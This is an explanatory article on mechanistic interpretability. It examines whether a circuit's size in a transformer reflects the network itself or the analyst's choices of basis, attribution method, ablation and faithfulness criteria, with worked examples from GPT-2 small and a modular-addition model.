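# Is circuit complexity a fact about the network or about the chosen basis?

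## What is a circuit, and what is counted when one is called small?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal computations, not only its inputs and outputs. One of its main tools is the circuit: a subset of the network's internal units, with the connections between them, that researchers hold responsible for a particular behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Researchers prefer small circuits, partly because a person can read them, and partly because a small circuit looks like evidence that the network does the job in a simple way. But the size of a circuit depends on which units the analyst counts, and researchers disagree about how much of the resulting number belongs to the network. (In theoretical computer science, "circuit complexity" means something else: the number of logic gates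 needed to compute a function.)

### The parts of a transformer

Most circuit research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 on which much of this research relies, the list has 768 entries. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds its result to the vector instead of replacing it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as two additions, where h is the residual stream as it enters the layer:

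h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

After any number of layers, the residual stream equals the token's starting vector plus the output of every component so far. Each output is a separate term in the sum, so a researcher can change one and see how the rest of the computation responds.

Attention heads move information between token positions. For each token, a head computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in all.

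An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the residual-stream vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to the original length. The entries of the long vector after the nonlinearity are the layer's hidden activations, and each entry is a neuron. The layer then adds the final vector, called the MLP output, to the residual stream. Neurons and output coordinates are easy to confuse because both are vector entries. But the neurons form what researchers call a privileged basis, because the nonlinearity acts on each entry separately, while every output coordinate mixes all the neurons.

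### From a network to a graph

To look for a circuit, researchers represent the network as a graph. The nodes are its components, and an edge runs from one node to a later one that takes the first node's output as input. The residual stream keeps every earlier contribution, so a head in the first layer has edges to heads in the last layer as well as the next. The analyst chooses how fine to make the nodes. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) lists several options: whole heads and MLP layers, the separate inputs of each head, individual neurons, or a separate node for each token position. Its graph of GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges.

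To isolate a circuit in this graph, the analyst picks the nodes or edges to keep, usually by attribution (an estimate of how much each one contributed to the output), and runs the model with all the others temporarily ablated. Ablating a unit means replacing its activation with zero, an average, or its value on some other input, so that it no longer carries information about the current input. If the model still performs the task, the kept part is a candidate circuit.

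The most studied example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour, called indirect object identification, to 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

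### Faithfulness and completeness

A test of a circuit needs a score for the task. A common one is the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for the right word and for a wrong one. Let m(C) be the average score when everything outside the circuit C is ablated, m(M) the score of the whole model, and m(∅) the score with every node ablated. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, define faithfulness as the share of the model's performance that the circuit keeps:

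Faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Completeness reverses the experiment. The analyst ablates the circuit and leaves everything else, written M∖C, running:

Completeness = [m(M∖C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

An ideal circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0, so for completeness a low score is good.

Suppose the whole model favours the right verb by 4.0 logits, and by 0.5 with everything ablated. An analyst keeps 20 nodes, ablates the rest, and gets 3.3, so faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5), or 0.80. The analyst then ablates those 20 nodes, restores the others, and gets 1.9, so completeness is (1.9 − 0.5) / 3.5, or 0.40. The circuit alone recovers most of the performance, but two fifths remains without it, so some other part of the model can evidently do part of the same work.

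Wang and colleagues describe an extreme case of this, a model with two identical sub-circuits running in parallel, either of which is enough to produce the answer. One of them alone has faithfulness 1. Its completeness is also 1, the worst possible score, because the other still produces the answer when the first is removed. An analyst who requires only faithfulness can therefore report a circuit half the size of one that must also be complete.

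Similarly, when Wang and colleagues ablated all the main name-copying heads in GPT-2 small at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. The full set of 26 heads scores 3.10 against the model's 3.56, or 87% (they divide the scores directly, without subtracting m(∅)). A smaller circuit, without the backups and without two heads that push against the right answer, came within 0.1 of the model's score. Since this circuit was no less faithful with at least ten fewer heads, the reason to prefer the larger one is completeness. Their completeness test is stricter than the formula above, because it requires the circuit and the model to stay alike when any subset of the circuit is removed. Even the 26-head circuit failed this test for some subsets.

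Neither score alone determines how large a circuit should be, since the whole model is perfectly faithful to itself. Adding units usually increases faithfulness, and the analyst decides where to stop. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of finding circuits, measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and compares methods by the whole curve, so no stopping point is needed.

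### Why researchers stopped counting neurons

Counting neurons could make a simple computation look large. Early work studied neurons one at a time, but single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) recount in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions, as overlapping directions. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions but far more nearly perpendicular ones. If the network uses them, each neuron takes part in many features and each feature spreads over many neurons, so even a simple computation could involve many of them. Superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues point to work showing that neurons can respond to unrelated things even when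 there are enough neurons to give every feature its own.

A dictionary is a learned set of directions, called features, meant to recover the underlying directions. There are usually more features than dimensions in the space, and they are chosen so that a sum of only a few approximates any given activation. An analyst can then make features the nodes of the graph and ask which of them a behaviour depends on.

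The usual way to learn a dictionary is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on another network's activations. It rewrites an activation vector x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

where the v's are the features, the f's say how strongly each one is present, b is a constant, and ε is the error term, the part of x that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Training penalises both the size of ε and the total of the f's, which pushes most of the f's to zero. Marks and colleagues used dictionaries with 64 times as many features as dimensions, and the error still held between 1% and 15% of the variance in the activations. They put the error terms into the graph as nodes of their own. An error node is a whole vector of unexplained material, but in a count of nodes it weighs the same as a single feature.

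### One circuit, several sizes

Even after the analyst has chosen units and a test, a circuit's "size" can mean several things, including its number of nodes or edges, and the choice can change a comparison between models. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) allows either measure and notes that the number of possible edges grows with the square of the number of nodes. Ten nodes allow 45 edges, and 100 nodes allow 4,950. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced circuits for the Mary-and-John task one prompt at a time. They found an average of 85 nodes and 154 edges in GPT-2 small, and 87 nodes and 215 edges in Gemma-2 2B, a much larger Google model. The circuits have nearly the same number of nodes, but Gemma's have 40% more edges.

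The count depends just as much on how token positions are treated. Wang and colleagues' 26 heads are 18% of the heads in GPT-2 small, but the figure in their introduction is 1.1%. There they count each head separately at every position, which multiplies the total by about sixteen for sentences of about sixteen tokens. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, also treat one unit at two positions as two nodes. Conmy and colleagues count connections instead, and report the same 26-head circuit as 1,041 edges. None of these figures accounts for the MLP layers in the original experiments. Wang and colleagues left all of them running, although the model cannot do the task if every MLP after the first is removed.

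*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes one convention for converting between counts, which the MIB benchmark uses. A node counts as all of its outgoing edges, and one coordinate of a node's output vector counts as a proportional fraction of those edges. This puts coarse and fine circuits on a common scale, but the conversion rate is stipulated rather than measured in a network.

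A circuit's size also depends on whether the circuit is for one prompt or a whole task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) took the top-scoring 10% of nodes as the circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, and defined the task's circuit as the nodes that appear in at least half of those prompt circuits. The task circuit covered a median of 88.6% of each prompt's circuit when the nodes were heads and MLP layers, but only 3.9% when they were neurons. Even in the model with the fewest neurons, a single prompt's circuit has more than 22,000 of them, and only a small fraction recur often enough to be in the task circuit. The neuron circuit for a whole task therefore tends to be much smaller than the circuit for one of its prompts. If Li and Subramani had kept every neuron that appeared for any prompt, the task circuit would have been far larger.

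Finally, an analyst can report a circuit's size as a count or as a share of the model. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted circuits for a copying task from five models in the Pythia family. The circuits in Pythia-1b keep fewer edges than those in Pythia-410m but a larger share of the edges available. Pythia-1b has more parameters but fewer layers and heads, so its full graph has fewer edges. Which model has the simpler circuit therefore depends on whether the analyst compares counts or shares.

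### Two answers

One answer to the title question is that a small circuit is evidence of a simple mechanism. Ablation is an experiment on the network, and it can fail. If the computation needed every head, no set of 26 heads out of 144 could carry a behaviour with the rest replaced by averages. The choice of subset also matters. For most of the tasks they studied, Li and Subramani found that ablating the recurring nodes reduced performance more than ablating a random set of the same size and make-up. A circuit can also support predictions. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if the heads work by detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%, while an extra mention of the already repeated name caused no such errors. They concede that someone could have found these examples without the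 circuit, but it is hard to see how an artefact of bookkeeping would have led to them.

The opposing answer is that a small circuit is evidence of a convenient set of units. A behaviour might depend on a single direction in the residual stream that draws equally on all 768 coordinates. The behaviour then involves 768 units if we count coordinates but only one if we count directions, even though the model's weights and outputs are the same. An analyst free to choose any dictionary could, for almost any behaviour, add an entry for exactly the quantity it needs and report a circuit with one node. Using the network's built-in parts as units does not obviously help, since Sharkey and colleagues argue that networks "do not naturally decompose into architectural components", including attention heads. Researchers also choose how to test a circuit. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are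 Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that each used a different ablation method. They conclude that faithfulness scores reflect researchers' methods as well as the circuit's components. Bayat Makou and colleagues accept this dependence, writing that their definition of a circuit "intentionally depends on the method".

One reply to the one-node trick is that it moves the complexity into the dictionary, so a full count should include the dictionary. Description length, for example, does this by counting the bits needed to state the whole explanation. Defenders of circuit size can also rely on the ordering of circuits rather than on absolute numbers, just as the longer of two planks is longer in both inches and centimetres. If one behaviour needs fewer heads, fewer neurons and fewer features than another at the same faithfulness, then that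 ordering is plausibly a fact about the network, even though none of the counts is. If the ordering flips when the units change, circuit size measures much less about the network.

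## Which changes of basis leave a network's behaviour unchanged?

A change of basis, unlike a switch from inches to centimetres, can reverse which of two activations looks simpler. For example, one rotation swaps the vectors (1, 0, 0, 0) and (½, ½, ½, ½). The first has one active unit and the second has four, but both have length 1 because 4 × (½)² = 1. An analyst who counts active units would call the first activation simpler before the rotation and the second simpler after it.

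The rotation doesn't have to change what the network does. Suppose the next layer applies weights (3, 0, 0, 0) to the activations (1, 0, 0, 0) and gets 3. The rotation turns the activations into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). If we rotate the weights too, they become (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5), and the result is still 4 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 3.

A property belongs to the function a network computes only if it stays the same under every rewriting of the network that preserves the function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys such rewritings. In its strictest definition, a change g to the parameters θ is a symmetry if f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) for every input x. Some of these rewritings change sparsity, meaning how few coordinates are non-zero, so sparsity is not a property of the function. It can still be a fact about a particular network, just as two programs with identical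 outputs can differ in length. But someone who calls a behaviour simple because few coordinates are active is describing one way of writing the network down rather than the function it computes.

### The symmetries of a transformer

The largest family of symmetries rotates the residual stream. Let Q be a rotation matrix, so that QᵀQ is the identity. Replace every residual vector x by Qx, multiply each matrix that reads from the stream by Qᵀ on the right, and multiply each matrix that writes to it by Q on the left. For an MLP layer with nonlinearity σ, this gives

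Q W_out σ(W_in Qᵀ Q x) = Q W_out σ(W_in x)

*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the rotation cancels before the nonlinearity and is reapplied after it. Each neuron therefore receives the same input as before, and the layer's output is rotated like the rest of the stream. The rotation can change every residual coordinate without changing any of the network's predictions.

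Normalisation layers limit which changes of basis leave a network's behaviour unchanged. Most transformers rescale the residual vector before passing it to each layer. One common method, RMSNorm, divides by the root mean square of the entries, which depends only on the vector's length and so is unchanged by rotation. But RMSNorm then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain. LayerNorm, the method in GPT-2, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1). Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that if the gains stay where they are and differ between coordinates, RMSNorm permits only reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs. LayerNorm permits reordering the coordinates and flipping all their signs together.

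This restriction comes from how the weights are stored. An engineer can fold the gains into the neighbouring matrices without changing the function, and *SliceGPT* (2024), a paper on compressing language models, shows how to convert a LayerNorm network to RMSNorm form. After that, any rotation is allowed. Even the restricted changes can undermine claims about particular coordinates. When Sweeney relabelled a model's residual coordinates, the effects of steering it (adding a chosen vector to its activations) changed by less than 0.0001, but the lists of its ten most important coordinates before and after the relabelling had no entries in common.

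A second symmetry lies inside each attention head. A head scores how strongly one token should attend to another by multiplying a query vector, W_Q x, by a key vector, W_K y. The score is xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K y, so only the product W_Qᵀ W_K matters. For any invertible matrix A, we can replace W_Q by A W_Q and W_K by (Aᵀ)⁻¹ W_K, and A cancels. The simplest case doubles every query and halves every key. Counting the active coordinates of a query vector therefore reveals little about the head, although the product matrix is well defined. (Some models normalise queries and keys separately, which leaves fewer such changes available.)

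MLP neurons allow less freedom. We can reorder them, as long as their incoming and outgoing weights move with them. If the nonlinearity is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, we can also double a neuron's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones, because ReLU(2z) = 2 ReLU(z). A neuron with activation 3 and outgoing weight 2 then has activation 6 and weight 1, and contributes 6 either way. Rescaling can therefore change a ranking of neurons by raw activation without changing their ranking by contribution.

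All of these changes preserve the number of heads and neurons. Rotating the residual stream can change the size of a circuit made of residual coordinates, but Wang and colleagues' circuit still has 26 heads. Other ways of rewriting a network can change the number of neurons. If a layer has an unused neuron, we can turn it into a copy of a working one and give each copy half the outgoing weight. This adds a neuron to the mechanism without changing the function, so under the strict test the number of neurons is not a property of the function either. It is harder to change than the number of active coordinates, because changing it means building a different set of neurons.

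### Why neurons have a privileged basis

Rotating the activations inside an MLP layer can change the network's behaviour because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. For example, ReLU sends (1, −1) to (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) clockwise by 45 degrees, we get (0, −√2). ReLU sends that to (0, 0), and rotating back leaves (0, 0). If we rotate anticlockwise instead, we get (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Neither result matches the (1, 0) we get without rotating.

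This is why the neurons form a privileged basis and the coordinates of the MLP output do not. This difference gives some reason to expect smaller circuits among neurons than among output coordinates, and Arora and colleagues measured such a gap. But a privileged basis only makes it possible for individual axes to matter, and whether they do in a trained network is an empirical question. Vision researchers disagreed about it long before anyone traced circuits in language models.

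Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked at the images that most strongly activated a single unit in an image classifier. These images had something in common, such as a round stroke in a handwritten digit, but so did the images that scored highest along a random direction, which is a mixture of all the units. They concluded that the meaning is in the space of activations as a whole and that single units are no more meaningful than random directions.

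In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced this inspection by eye with a score. The score measured how well the image regions where a unit was most active overlapped with regions that people had labelled as showing objects, materials, colours and other concepts. They then applied a random rotation to a layer of 256 units in AlexNet, an image classifier. The number of distinct concepts that at least one unit matched fell by 80%, and partial rotations caused smaller falls. The rotated layer held the same information, since the next layer could undo the rotation. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) repeated the experiment on AlexNets trained on two other image collections and again found a large drop.

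Bau and colleagues have the better evidence. Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the most extreme images for each direction, and people are good at finding a common theme in ten pictures. Bau and colleagues' score can detect only concepts that someone labelled. Still, if the axes were arbitrary, rotation should have produced a different set of matches of about the same size.

### Residual axes and the optimiser

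In practice, some axes of the residual stream stand out, even though they ought to be arbitrary because the stream has no coordinate-wise nonlinearity. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined a language model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates sometimes took extreme values. A feature pointing in a random direction should rarely produce such extremes, because it would put only about 1/36 (1/√1280) of its size into each coordinate.

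Elhage and colleagues also measured kurtosis, which is high when a few values are far larger than the rest. If features pointed in random directions, the coordinates of an activation vector should follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. The model's kurtosis was far higher, but fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. To find the cause, they swapped LayerNorm for a version with no preferred axes, but the outliers remained. Rotating the whole trained model hardly changed its loss, so rounding errors were not making it depend on its axes. That left Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers, as the main remaining candidate.

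Adam scales each weight's updates using a running average of that weight's squared gradient. Squaring entries one at a time gives different results in different coordinates, so Adam's path through training depends on the basis. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) follows the gradient itself, so its path does not. In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus tested whether this difference matters by training the same 12-million-parameter language model with each optimiser. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with SGD, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

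The choice of axes can also influence what a network learns. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) trained pairs of small transformers that started as the same function. Singh rotated the queries and keys of every head together in one network of each pair, which leaves their product unchanged, and trained both networks on the same data in the same order. Under SGD, they differed by no more than rounding error. Under Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their query-key products differed by 56%.

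Adam may also benefit from the original parameter axes. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that Adam trains worse when the entire parameter space is randomly rotated. Elhage and colleagues found that training was no worse when they put fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers, but those rotations mixed only residual coordinates. Their result suggests that the outliers are a by-product of training that the model does not need. Since most of the 1,280 coordinates were not outliers, the outliers are weak support for treating every residual coordinate as a unit.

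### Models trained from different seeds

If the residual axes were meaningful in general, two models trained the same way from different random starting weights might use them similarly. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine such versions of Pythia-70m, a small language model with 512 residual coordinates. McCann trained an SAE on one model and applied it to the others. In the later layers, it did worse than predicting the average activation. McCann then fitted one rotation for each pair of models at each point in the network to bring their activations on the same text as close together as possible. With these rotations applied, the SAE accounted for 85% to 99% of the variance.

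The fitted rotations looked random. Their average distance from the identity matrix (no rotation) was 31.99, close to the 32.00 expected for a random rotation in 512 dimensions, and their other statistics also matched. They were no closer to a reordering of coordinates than random rotations are. If this is right, "coordinate 17" in one model corresponds to a mixture of nearly all the coordinates in another, and a list of important residual coordinates describes only the model it came from.

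McCann's findings are good evidence against comparing raw coordinates between models, but only suggestive evidence that the models share the same features up to rotation. After the correction, the correlation between a feature's activity in one model and in another averaged only 0.25 to 0.44. In a smaller model, an SAE could reconstruct random noise with matching mean and covariance almost as well as real activations, so good reconstruction does not prove that the features match. McCann also could not align the small models' weights by rotation. SAEs trained separately on different Pythia models had features pointing in similar directions even before any correction, which is hard to reconcile with random rotation. Their average best cosine similarity was above 0.9 in the middle layers, while the best match among a few thousand unrelated directions in 512 dimensions should be around 0.2. McCann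 attributes the failed transfer to the half of the SAE that converts activations into features, but the directions used to rebuild the activations should rotate as well.

### Modular addition in the Fourier basis

In some networks, a change of basis reduces a mechanism from hundreds of units to a handful. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-layer transformer trained to add two numbers modulo 113, where counting returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The model has 512 neurons, and most of them take part in the addition.

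Nanda and colleagues found that the model adds numbers by adding angles. For a given frequency k, it represents the number a as a point on a circle at angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, using the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). It does the same for b. The attention and MLP layers then combine the two points using standard identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

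Angles wrap around after a full turn, which implements the modulus. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 when c is correct. With a single frequency, the nearest wrong answers score 0.998, so the margin is tiny. But the wrong answers that score close to 1 differ between frequencies, so adding several frequencies together leaves the correct answer clearly ahead.

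The trained model used five frequencies. Each has a cosine and a sine, so ten directions in the space of neuron activations should be enough to determine the output. The matrix that maps neurons to the model's output scores is almost exactly a sum of ten terms, one for each direction, with an error below 0.55% of the matrix's size. An analyst could therefore count more than 400 neurons, ten directions or five frequencies in the same network.

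The Fourier transform was the analysts' choice, and its sparse result is evidence of structure in the network. Any list of 113 numbers can be written exactly as a sum of waves, but the transform does not guarantee that only a few waves will matter. The matrix that turns numbers into vectors had substantial weight at only six of 56 possible frequencies, whereas an arbitrary matrix would have had some weight at all of them.

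The ablations are stronger evidence. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Nanda and colleagues also ablated the neuron activations. Keeping only the part that lay along the ten directions halved the loss. Removing only that part raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than guessing at random among 113 answers (4.73). The original loss was about 0.00000024, so the improvements matter less than the fact that discarding 502 of 512 dimensions did no damage.

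The network depends on five planes, and the analyst chooses the axes within each one. Shifting the phase of a cosine and sine together gives another pair of directions in the same plane that works equally well, so these experiments do not single out the ten axes. The five frequencies pass the test set out earlier because they appear in the output scores as a function of a and b, and no rewriting that preserves the function can change those scores.

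The neurons remain relevant when the computation is described in the Fourier basis. For each of 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency explains over 85% of the variation in activity, and Nanda and colleagues describe the computation as "mostly aligned with the neuron basis". These neurons can be grouped by frequency, and one group has 44 members.

This network uses five frequencies, but other networks trained on modular addition can use a different number. *Progress measures* itself reports a range of models, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes work in which one-layer networks without attention used every available frequency, while transformers used far fewer. The use of frequencies is more consistent than their number. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), Fourier features also reliably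 emerge from random starting weights in two-layer networks. But the Fourier transform suits this task because the numbers form a cycle, and networks trained on other mathematical groups need a different description, as *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) notes. Nobody knows in advance which transform to try for most of what a language model does.

### Computing a basis from the network

Researchers can instead derive the basis from the network's own activations and gradients. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, developed a method for this called the Local Interaction Basis. It first uses principal component analysis to find the directions along which a layer's activations vary most, and discards those along which they do not vary. It then uses gradients to find the directions that most affect the next layer, aligns the axes with them and discards any that have no effect. The aim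 is a basis in which each feature interacts with only a few features in the next layer. Rotating the original coordinates rotates the variances and gradients too, so the method should find the same features whichever rotated version of the network it starts from.

The method worked on small models. In a modular-addition transformer, the features fell into clusters that corresponded to separate Fourier frequencies, although nothing about waves is built into the procedure. Apollo Research describes the published example as cherry-picked, but it is still useful evidence that the frequencies were in the network. The method also found sparser interactions in a small image classifier.

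The Local Interaction Basis largely failed on language models. Compared with principal component analysis alone, it made interactions only slightly sparser in a model with one million parameters, and no sparser in GPT-2 small. The researchers found no interpretable features in either model. They think the likely explanation is superposition, because the basis can have at most as many axes as the space has dimensions, which would be too few to give each feature its own.

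## How do the rules for finding and testing a circuit change its size?

Even after an analyst chooses a basis, such as the MLP neurons, the circuit's size depends on how the analyst scores each unit's importance, what replaces the units outside the circuit, and how high a unit must score to stay in it. These choices can change the circuit's size even for a function of two numbers.

### Scoring the units

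The most direct score comes from activation patching. The analyst runs the model on an original prompt x and on a second prompt x′ that differs in some crucial detail, such as which name appears twice. The analyst then runs x again, but gives one unit n the activation it had on x′. The unit's score is the change in the output measure m, averaged over many pairs of prompts:

score(n) = m(x, with n set to n(x′)) − m(x)

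Every unit needs its own run. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, so scoring them all on 100 pairs takes about 3.7 million runs.

Attribution patching estimates all the scores at once. The gradient ∂m/∂n measures how fast the output changes when n changes slightly, and the estimate multiplies it by the size of the actual replacement:

score(n) ≈ (n(x′) − n(x)) · ∂m/∂n

One backward pass gives the gradient for every unit, so each pair of prompts needs two forward passes and one backward pass. But the estimate is first-order: it assumes the output keeps changing at its initial rate. *AtP* (2024) describes two ways it misses important units. If a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, its gradient is close to zero, even though a large change to its query could redirect that attention. Large positive and negative effects can also cancel. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues,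 2025) compared the estimate with real activation patching on the Mary-and-John task. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006, so the estimates were almost useless.

Integrated gradients (IG) replaces the gradient at one point with an average along a path from a baseline value to the actual one:

IG(n) = (n(x) − n(x′)) · (average of ∂m/∂n along the path)

The sign is reversed because IG measures what the unit adds rather than the effect of removing it. Arora and colleagues distinguish several versions. One moves a single unit along the path and holds the other inputs to the calculation at their original values. Another moves the model's whole input, so all the units change together. Both need several backward passes (Arora and colleagues used ten). Measuring from a baseline is older than circuit research. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*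 (2017) points out that it can give a unit credit even where the gradient is zero.

Relevance patching (RelP) needs only one backward pass, because it takes the gradient of a simplified model. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues simplify the model by fixing the parts that make a transformer nonlinear to their values on the current prompt: the divisor in each normalisation layer, the attention weights, and the factor by which an activation function scales its input. For example, the SiLU function multiplies its input z by a number σ(z) between 0 and 1, and RelP treats that number as a constant. The score is calculated as in attribution patching, but with the simplified model's gradient in place of the real one.

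Many recent MLP layers also multiply two quantities, and activation times gradient then counts the output twice. If a layer multiplies 3 by 4, each factor gets a credit of 12, for a total of 24 when the output is only 12. RelP corrects this by halving the gradient, so each factor gets 6. Arora and colleagues prove that with this rule and a baseline of zero, the scores sum to the output.

RelP's correlation with activation patching on GPT-2 Large's MLP outputs was 0.956. But RelP freezes the attention weights, so a unit gets no credit for changing where a head attends, as some heads in the Mary-and-John circuit do.

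A better approximation does not always produce a better circuit. Arora and colleagues compared methods on the MIB benchmark by their circuits' average distance from perfect faithfulness across circuit sizes, so lower is better. For edges between heads and MLP layers in Llama 3.1, the distance was 0.08 for both attribution patching and RelP, and 0.10 and 0.16 for two versions of IG. Scoring nodes instead of edges made a much larger difference than changing the method, raising attribution patching's distance to 0.45.

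### A circuit of zero, one or two units

Consider a network whose output is min(1, a + b), the sum of two units capped at 1. Both units have activation 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the second, so the output is 1 on the first and 0 on the second. The rules disagree about how many units belong in the circuit:

| Rule | Calculation | Units selected |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, so removing either unit changes nothing | 0 |
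| Attribution patching | The sum is 2, above the cap, so both gradients are 0 | 0 |
| IG, moving one unit | The other unit keeps the sum at or above the cap, so both scores are 0 | 0 |
| Smallest sufficient set | min(1, 1 + 0) = 1, so either unit is enough | 1 |
| IG, moving both units | Each unit scores ½ | 2 |
| RelP | Each unit scores ½ | 2 |

IG gives each unit a score of ½ by moving both units from 0 to 1 together. When each has reached t, the output is min(1, 2t), so the gradient for each unit is 1 until t = ½ and 0 after that, which averages ½. RelP treats the capped sum as the sum times a factor. At a sum of 2 the factor is ½, and freezing it gives ½a + ½b.

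All of these results are correct. Neither unit is necessary while the other is present, either is sufficient alone, and both contribute to the sum. A search that tests units one at a time and leaves out each one whose removal does no harm would also end with one unit. Which unit remains depends on the order of the search. If it tests a first, it removes a, and b can then no longer be removed without harm.

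Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) generalise this example in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They call it an OR gate because one active input is enough. In an AND gate every input is necessary, and in an ADDER each input contributes separately. Removing one unit at a time from a normal run reveals the inputs to an AND gate but can miss those to an OR gate. Starting from the second prompt and restoring one unit at a time can miss the inputs to an AND gate but reveals those to an OR gate, since restoring a alone raises min(1, a + b) from 0 to 1.

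The size then depends on the standard of success, as it did for the model with two identical sub-circuits. The smallest faithful circuit needs every edge into an AND gate but only one edge into each OR gate. The smallest complete circuit needs every edge into an OR gate but only one edge into each AND gate.

OR gates seem to occur in real models. When Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 small in both directions, the edges they classified as OR inputs for the Mary-and-John task came almost entirely from heads with the same function. This is consistent with the backup heads that Wang and colleagues had found. For the same number of edges, circuits from the combined search were about as faithful as those from removal alone, and removing the combined-search circuits did more damage. However, the proportions of AND, OR and ADDER edges varied with the search method, so they are not a reliable measure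 of the mix of gates in the model.

### What replaces an ablated unit

To test a circuit, researchers have to assign some value to the units outside it. The three usual choices are zero ablation, mean ablation and resample ablation, which uses the units' values on another prompt, as activation patching does. Less common choices include adding random noise to the input vectors and using the constant that increases the model's loss least.

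Li and Subramani note that zero is an arbitrary value to the model. Suppose a neuron's activation is always 5, and later layers depend on that value. The neuron carries no information about the prompt, so replacing its activation with its average, or with its value on another prompt, changes nothing. Setting it to zero could break the model. Of these three methods, only zero ablation requires the circuit to include this neuron.

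Miller and colleagues found such a case in a tiny transformer that engineers had compiled from a program, so its true algorithm was known. At each position, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information while resample ablation preserves it, so the correct circuit has one more edge under zero ablation. Conmy and colleagues had tested three search methods based on resampling against the larger circuit, and none recovered it perfectly. Miller and colleagues removed the extra edge from that target and adapted two methods to score edges directly. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly.

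Miller and colleagues conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task". For the Mary-and-John sentences, they recommend zero ablation if an analyst wants to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all. Mean ablation over similar sentences leaves that mechanism running and isolates the choice between names. Circuits found with these two methods can justifiably differ in size because they are circuits for different tasks.

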